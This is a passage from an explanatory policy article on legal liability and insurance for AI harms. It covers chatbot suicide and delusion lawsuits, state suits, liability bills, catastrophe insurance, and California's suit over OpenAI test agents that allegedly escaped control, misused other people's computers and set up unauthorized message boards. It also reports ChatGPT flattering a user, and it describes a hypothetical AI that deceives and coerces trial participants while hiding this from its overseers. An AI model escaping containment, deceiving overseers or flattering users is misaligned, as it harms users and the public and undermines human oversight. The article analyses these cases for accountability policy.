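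Conway said that the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Her ruling left open whether the chatbots' output is speech, although some headlines reported that chatbots had lost their free speech rights. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory".

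FIRE has a point, because people use chatbots to get ideas and information, and a government that could punish any harmful answer would have a lot of control over what they read. Still, a ruling that the output is speech wouldn't end these cases. Unlike a songwriter, a chatbot's developer can build a system that recognizes when a particular user is suicidal and changes its response. A court could protect discussion of suicide in general and still require the company to act when a user describes a plan.

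### The private suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

Some claims come from families of people who killed themselves. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son Mathias into dark philosophical discussions, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he became suicidal. Other claims concern delusions. Allan Brooks says ChatGPT convinced him over several months that he had made a major mathematical discovery. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's logs and found that ChatGPT had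 agreed with him in 86% of exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Those figures are good evidence of how the model behaved, but they don't prove it caused his illness.

OpenAI's main legal argument is that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability doesn't apply. It also says that it has kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and directs people to real-world support, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still undecided at the start of December. Coordinating the 33 cases settles only where they are heard, but one judge's ruling on that question could now affect all of them.

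A federal court has made a similarly limited ruling, letting a lawsuit against OpenAI continue without deciding whether the company did anything wrong. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss the case because a state court was already considering his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve every issue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

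The Florida State University cases are harder for the plaintiffs because a third person committed the crime. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, alleges that the gunman had more than 200 exchanges with ChatGPT and that it told him when the student union was busiest. Besides negligence and defective design, she claims "negligent entrustment", which makes people liable for handing a dangerous object to someone they should know can't use it safely. The comparison has some basis because OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account. But she would have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that he couldn't be trusted to use ChatGPT safely.

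Joshi also anticipates in her complaint a defence under Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of information somebody else provided. She argues that the law doesn't protect OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own answers. This seems right for most chatbot output, although OpenAI might have a better defence when ChatGPT just quotes a website.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The first argument is strong for a single answer that anyone could find in a library, but weaker if the conversations, taken together, would have shown a reasonable reader that someone was planning an attack.

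### Florida and the eight states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under the state's consumer law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages and court orders.

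OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that it raised questions of federal law and that federal law displaced the state's consumer claims. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

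On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. All but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also cite the Hugging Face intrusion, over which California sued separately in November.

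OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company also says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since said some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

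The states' deception claims avoid several of Dana's problems. A state that can show OpenAI said something misleading about ChatGPT doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, and it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The First Amendment also gives companies little protection for misleading advertising. But deception claims concern what the company said, so a developer can reduce its risk by saying less about safety, without making its model any safer.

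These suits may never produce a clear rule. Garcia settled, and in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over claims of harm to children on social media. A settlement can compensate people and change a product, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of other developers.

### Three ways to write the rule down

Legislators could decide for themselves whether AI models count as products. The Future of Life Institute has written a model bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, and Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act. The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive.

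| | Model state bill | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A text for states to adopt | Introduced in September 2025 | Applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| What it covers | Frontier models and their outputs | AI systems generally | All commercial software, including AI |
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | Depends on the state's product law | For design and warnings, but not for a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | No |
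| When another company changes the model | The developer stays liable unless it couldn't have foreseen the change and the change caused the harm | A company that substantially modifies the system can be liable | A company that substantially modifies the product becomes its manufacturer |

The model bill would help Dana most. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying its model had acted unexpectedly. The developer would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could count missing records against it. Contracts that make customers pay for the developer's liability would be void.

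The developer and the start-up would also be jointly liable. Suppose a jury awards Dana $4 million and assigns 70% of the blame to the start-up, which has only $200,000. She could collect the other $3.8 million from the developer, even though its share of the blame came to only $1.2 million. The bill limits joint liability "to the extent" that each company's conduct caused the harm, so the developer's lawyers would probably argue that it owes less.

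Its definition of a frontier model covers any model that can work in at least two areas of thinking, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if it ran without human control. That would include the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which SB 53 misses, but it might also include many small chatbots. A narrower definition would be easier to defend if the aim is to regulate a few large developers.

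The AI LEAD Act is more modest. Two of its four routes to liability are essentially negligence, so Dana would still have to prove that the developer was careless or that the system was unreasonably dangerous. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. States could keep stronger protections.

The EU directive treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, which rules out the argument OpenAI is making in San Francisco. Compensation covers medically recognized psychological harm, so it could help people who suffered delusions. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely.

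Under the directive, a developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that may come up often with frontier models. The directive's introduction also states that information isn't a product, so someone in Dana's position in Europe might face the same argument about whether software or advice hurt her. The Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in early 2025.

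### Should following a safety plan protect a developer?

Other bills would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from suits over errors in AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish technical documentation and keep it up to date. The act wouldn't affect Dana, who had no professional helping her. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, concerned much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would have protected a frontier developer that published its safety plans and reports, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

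The main argument for a shield is predictability. Without one, dozens of juries may each decide what reasonable care was after hearing about a death, and none of them will hear from the people the same model helped. Developers might respond by making their models refuse all medical questions. That would prevent Dana's injury, but it would also deny good advice to someone who can't afford a doctor. A shield could also give companies a much stronger reason to follow their safety plans than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does.

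Developers write their own safety plans, so a liability shield for following the plan would reward them for promising less. SB 53 already gives them a reason to do so, and with a shield they could also write an easy plan, follow it and avoid paying for the harm. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm, but the plan doesn't mention it. A developer that might have to pay for the harm has a good reason to take the precaution, but a shield would remove that reason and leave the victims to bear the loss.

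A liability shield could also keep information hidden. Lawsuits let plaintiffs demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and Florida's complaint relies heavily on such documents and testimony. If a judge had to dismiss a case as soon as the developer produced its published plan, the public might never learn that employees had warned about the problem.

A fairer version would let a developer use its plan as evidence of care but wouldn't give the developer immunity. An independent body would set the plan's minimum content and check that the developer followed the plan. A jury would then presume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption should apply only to risks the plan addresses, so a good plan for preventing biological attacks wouldn't help the developer against Dana's claim.

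## Can liability deter a disaster the company could not pay for?

A court can make a developer pay a victim $4 million if the developer has the money. But if one of its models helped someone release a pathogen that killed a million people, the claims would exceed everything the company owned. The company would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Because it can't lose more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster.

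Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's work carries a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve the chance. It would save society an average of $500 million a year, so it is worth buying. But the company has only $50 billion to lose, so the precaution would cut its own expected loss from $50 million to $25 million a year. A company that cares only about money would not spend $100 million to save $25 million.

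This precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion to lose. Measures that limit the damage can be even less attractive to the company. Suppose a better shutdown system would reduce the cost of the disaster from $1 trillion to $200 billion. That would save society $800 million a year on average, but the company would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a model that kills a million people: once the damages exceed what the company can pay, it has no financial reason to care about further harm.

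Some developers can pay for much larger disasters than others. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which of them could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had few physical assets in 2025 but might have raised the money from investors. Both have grown a lot since. Even Alphabet's net assets, though, would fall well short of a $1 trillion judgment.

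### Other weaknesses of liability

Victims may be unable to prove what caused the disaster. A terrorist might use two chatbots, an open-weight model and a textbook, then delete the logs. Sometimes a developer contributes to harm in a way no court would recognize. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines that Meta releases an open-weight model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta wouldn't be liable, even though its release started the chain. Weil also points out that a bad enough catastrophe could leave no working courts.

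Executives may not care much about a rare disaster even if the company would have to pay for it. They often hold their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. With a 0.1% yearly risk, an executive who skips the precaution for five years saves the company $500 million and has a 99.5% chance of leaving before a disaster happens.

Developers might also expect the government to rescue them, or at least to pay for the emergency response and help the victims. Economists call this "charity hazard". It seems plausible for an industry that governments increasingly consider vital to national security. But Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that BP and its partners got little such help, and an angry public might want to punish AI companies rather than rescue them.

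Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that investigates whether its model could help build a weapon creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What the founders stand to lose

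The calculation above may understate the company's incentive to take the precaution. Owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Suppose creditors could seize $50 billion today, but the owners expect future profits worth another $300 billion. The owners then stand to lose $350 billion, and the precaution saves them $175 million a year, so they should buy it. Founders also care about their reputations and their own survival.

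Trout describes economic models in which a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident takes more care than society would want. But in the same models, a company that mainly fears losing to its competitors takes less care than we would expect from its limited assets alone. A start-up that loses billions of dollars a year while racing its rivals probably belongs in the second group.

Founders also have to believe in the danger for their stake to deter them. If owners with $350 billion at stake think the yearly risk is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the precaution will seem to save them only $1.75 million. Trout suspects that the company building the most powerful systems fastest will tend to be the one that most underestimates the risk. The founders' stake is therefore good protection against dangers that everyone in the industry accepts, but much weaker against disputed ones.

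### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would classify frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

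Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so the bill covers more than its title suggests. If bad medical advice from one developer's models seriously injured 500 people in a year, that would count as a catastrophe. The bill also covers some models that SB 53 misses, because the model that causes the harm can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as long as its developer has carried out a training run above that threshold.

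Under the act, every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly liable, and one that released model weights would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Start-ups and other customers that aren't frontier developers would owe nothing. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Weil adds that strict liability rewards a developer for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence mostly requires it to follow established ones.

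Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits that the developer doesn't get paid for. If a model helps find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients, so a developer that pays for all of its model's harms may do too little useful work. Weil would subsidize the useful work directly. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes customers pay twice, because many victims already have health insurance and companies pass on the cost of insuring them again. This objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which ordinary insurance often excludes.

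The bill would help most with disasters that cost between $1 billion and what the developer can pay. It wouldn't change the trillion-dollar example, because the $25 million figure was already based on the victims winning. The bill also doesn't require developers to hold insurance or reserves.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, meaning damages beyond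 compensation for the harm.

This could solve the problem in the earlier example. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each year of a serious failure, and 1% of such failures become the trillion-dollar disaster. After a near miss, a jury would charge the developer $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), which it can pay. Its expected damages would be about $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm to society. A precaution that halves the chance of failure would save the developer about $500 million, so it would have good reason to spend the $100 million.

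American courts are unlikely to award such sums today. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. The jury would also have to put a specific figure on a very uncertain risk. If the chance was really 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. But a regulator deciding whether to require a $100 million precaution only needs to know that the benefit is larger than the cost.

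Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disasters. For example, they could train a model to stop misbehaving in small, visible ways while its more dangerous tendencies remained. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the near misses and the disasters are connected. The proposal also can't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

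Under this approach, if a jury had decided that the Hugging Face intrusion revealed a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, Hugging Face could have collected $1 billion. But OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and let METR investigate, and its lawyers would probably have opposed both if they had expected a billion-dollar award. A legislature could reduce this problem by lowering the award against companies that promptly report a near miss.

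### Why insurance can't cover the whole loss

Compulsory insurance would make the company pay a yearly premium for the risk of a rare future loss. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion a year and could take $500 million off if the company took the precaution. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor find enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy its model, which would give insurers some of the power of a licensing office.

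An insurance requirement would have to accompany liability. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. An insurer has nothing to charge for if its client doesn't owe the victims anything.

However, nobody can sell a trillion dollars of cover. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and they also need that money for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. If the developer instead buys $20 billion of cover that pays out once its own $50 billion has gone, the total at stake rises to $70 billion. The precaution then saves the company and its insurer $35 million a year together, which is still far less than the precaution costs.

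### What insurers offer now

Most insurers are moving away from covering AI risk. *The coverage gap* reports that in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought permission for AI exclusions, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that by July insurers in all 50 states had approval to exclude AI. Older policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, but this "silent" cover is disappearing.

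Some specialists sell AI insurance, mostly for narrower problems. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. According to Shaping Tomorrow's summary of the results in *The Underwriting Brake* (2026), Munich Re covers models whose performance worsens over time, Armilla and Lloyd's cover false answers, and Coalition covers deepfakes. The largest buyers can't get as much cover as they want. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

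Insurers worry most about the same model failing everywhere at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They can't easily price the risk that a fault in a widely used model will produce thousands of claims together. Insurance normally relies on losses being fairly independent, as house fires usually are, but a faulty update to a popular model can reach all of its users within a day.

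### When insurers make their clients safer

Trout, who works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, thinks compulsory cover could still reduce catastrophic risk, because insurers can inspect clients, do research and set rules as well as charge premiums. Insurers have to do enough of this work to outweigh moral hazard, in which insurance makes clients less careful because somebody else pays for part of the harm.

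Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Pressure from cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But Trout also cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits.

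Insurers tend to do more useful work when they have a lot of money at risk on a few large clients, because they can't wait to learn from a disaster as they might from thousands of small claims. A specialist insurer with little competition also has more reason to fund safety research, because rivals can't copy the results and undercut its prices. Strict liability helps because it makes preventing harm more useful than legal manoeuvres.

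For frontier AI, Trout concludes that a broad requirement to carry about $100 million of insurance would achieve very little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead ban captives and require the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for specified catastrophes.

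The market probably wouldn't supply this by itself. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million. Trout expects few offers much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a pool and sell the cover at a higher price.

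Trout mainly hopes the mutual would fix problems other than bankruptcy. Developers underinvest in safety research partly because competitors can use the results, and one company's disaster would damage every developer's reputation. A mutual could pay for shared research and inspect each member. Nuclear operators built a similar system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and inspections by their industry institute now affect their premiums.

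Nuclear operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it didn't prevent the accident. A mutual insurer for AI companies would also belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain. Five competitors might be keen to catch each other's shortcuts, or they might quietly agree to be lenient. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical of the whole approach. Cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure individual companies are, and the risks of frontier AI are probably harder to judge. Trout replies that even crude premiums based on a company's size would discourage some risky activity. That seems right, but such premiums would do little to reward careful developers over careless ones.

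### The nuclear industry's shared fund

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance with a limit on what nuclear companies owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident costs more, the second layer requires the owners of all 95 large reactors to share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

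Victims benefit because operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe accident. At Three Mile Island, adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

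A fund like this would be harder to build for AI, because about five leading American developers would have to share the cost. Each would owe $3 billion toward a $15 billion fund, or $200 billion toward a $1 trillion fund.

The limit on liability would also weaken deterrence for the richest companies. Suppose a developer could pay the full $1 trillion. Without a limit, the precaution would save the developer $500 million a year, so it would buy it. With a $16.3 billion limit, the precaution would save it about $8 million, even if it had to pay the whole $16.3 billion alone. Trout thinks a sufficiently high limit would do little harm, because beyond some point larger damages hardly change what companies do. Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil has the better argument, because a weak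 financial incentive is acceptable for nuclear power only when licences and inspections prevent most accidents.

Trout has also suggested that the government could charge premiums for the losses that private insurers can't cover. In the trillion-dollar example, it would charge $1 billion a year and halve the bill for a developer that took the precaution. This would give the developer a reason to take the precaution even though it could never pay for the disaster. But officials would have to estimate the 0.1% risk, and the federal flood insurance programme has had trouble pricing floods, which are much more common.

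### Which harms need rules in advance?

Liability can govern harms that victims can trace to a developer and the developer can pay for. These include many injuries like Dana's, most of the damage from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, and possibly accidents that cost several billion dollars. Strict liability would make the larger cases easier to win, and compulsory insurance would help when the developer is a start-up. Engineered pandemics, long power grid failures and loss of control over very capable AI need rules in advance, because the developer may be unable to pay and the victims may be unable to sue.

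A rule can work with much smaller sums. In the trillion-dollar example, the precaution costs $100 million and saves the company $25 million, so the company gains $75 million a year by skipping it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, any yearly fine above $150 million makes skipping it unprofitable, and a company with $50 billion can pay that. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small.

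To set rules in advance, officials have to know which precautions to require, and they will sometimes choose badly or miss a danger. Liability remains useful in those cases because it gives developers a reason to do more than the rules demand. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law, still thinks AI urgently needs rules in advance, with officials or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce risks. Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, accepts that it may not protect model weights from a foreign government's hackers. A developer may be unable to stop them no matter how much it would owe in damages, so Weil would consider security rules and direct government help.

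## What can courts do to a large AI company that breaks the law?

Courts can fine a company that breaks the law, take its profits, order it to change how it works, or appoint an outsider to monitor it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and asked a San Francisco court for the first three remedies. Both of the state's claims rely on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

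### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

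The state also accuses OpenAI of deception. OpenAI had told the public that these experiments were strictly controlled and constantly monitored, but Bonta says it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The unauthorized message boards that OpenAI researchers described to METR give his claim some support.

OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were, because opening a blocked web page and breaking into a foreign health database might each count as one. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to judge their severity. The state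 served a subpoena in September, and OpenAI allegedly responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

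Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, so the reply is partly fair, but it doesn't address the claims that OpenAI was careless or misled people. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta discussed the suit again. Neither side had made another publicly reported filing by early December.

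### Why the state used older laws

SB 53 doesn't specify how a developer must isolate a dangerous test, and state officials had already concluded that it didn't require a report about this one. A case about OpenAI's missing risk ratings would fit the statute better. Critics have made similar complaints since at least February, when OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim about an earlier model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). But such a case would have little to do with the intrusion, and SB 53's main enforcement section provides only for fines.

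Computer-crime law is also hard to apply, because it mainly punishes people who knowingly break into a system, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to find a customer who believed OpenAI and lost money. The attorney general can seek an order against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, according to the office's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*. OpenAI therefore could not avoid an order merely by saying that the attack is over.

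Private groups have a harder time using the same law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Mills reports that the nonprofits want the court to freeze AI training and deployment. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice, which may be hard to do for a disaster that hasn't happened.

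The second claim is public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with a right that many people share, such as the use of a road or a river. California's basic nuisance provisions date from 1872. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, including hospitals and power grids.

The nuisance claim looks weaker than the deception claim. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is bad for those customers but isn't obviously an injury to the whole community. The state will need to use the other incidents to show a continuing public danger.

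Companies have won some earlier nuisance cases and lost others. A California appeals court held three companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use in homes, and they eventually paid $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to cover dangerous products in general. OpenAI will probably make a similar argument about dangerous software. California can reply that its case concerns what OpenAI itself did during testing, which is closer to a factory leaking chemicals than to a shop selling them.

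### What the fines add up to

The table compares the maximum fines under several laws with the income of a company with annual revenue of 30 billion dollars or euros.

| Law | Maximum fine | How long the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 18 or 53 minutes |
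| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 3 seconds |
| Florida, consumer protection law | $10,000 per violation | 11 seconds |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

The EU fine would be €900 million. It is the only one in the table that grows with the company's size, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. In 2023, Irish regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion over data transfers, about 1% of its revenue, when the law allowed up to 4%.

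The maximum fine under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as a violation, OpenAI's two corporate defendants would owe at most $200,000 each, or $400,000 in total. A fine of $1 billion against one defendant would require at least 400,000 violations.

California courts have reached numbers like that before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a trial judge found that the company had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively, and counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws. The judge mostly counted how many times the company had circulated misleading material, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced it to $302 million, removing about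 34,000 violations that involved conversations between sales staff and doctors because the state hadn't proved what the staff said.

To use the same method, Bonta would have to identify particular misleading statements about safe testing and estimate how many people in California received them. If 400,000 customers received one, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. OpenAI would reply that a blog post is one statement however many people read it, and that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of how its maker isolates hacking experiments. But patients relied on the mesh brochures when deciding whether to have surgery. A judge also has to consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was, and how much the company can afford. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so even if the maximum were several billion dollars, the actual penalty could be smaller.

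If the chance of punishment is 20%, it takes a $250 million fine to deter a developer from skipping a $50 million safety test. Fines would reach that sum only with at least 250 violations of SB 53 or 100,000 of the Unfair Competition Law. In the EU, that sum is less than a third of the maximum fine.

### Taking the profits

California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the alleged violations, a remedy called disgorgement. A state law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general seek disgorgement even when no particular victim has a right to the money.

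Taking OpenAI's gains from the unsafe testing could yield more than the fines, but someone has to work out how large those gains were. The court could take what OpenAI saved by not building a better test environment, which might be a few million dollars. Or it could take the earnings from any product that reached customers sooner because of the tests. That might be billions, but OpenAI would argue that customers paid for a useful model and would have bought it anyway. A company can also gain from a shortcut while losing money overall, so its total profit or loss doesn't show how much it gained from the unsafe testing.

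A harsher remedy would make the developer delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms developed with users' pictures. In its complaint *In re OpenAI* (2024), the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to seek deletion and disgorgement over OpenAI's business practices. Deletion makes most sense when the violation produced the model, for instance when the company trained it on stolen data. It would be an odd remedy for failing to isolate a model properly during a test, unless the model was too dangerous to keep.

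### Orders a judge can enforce

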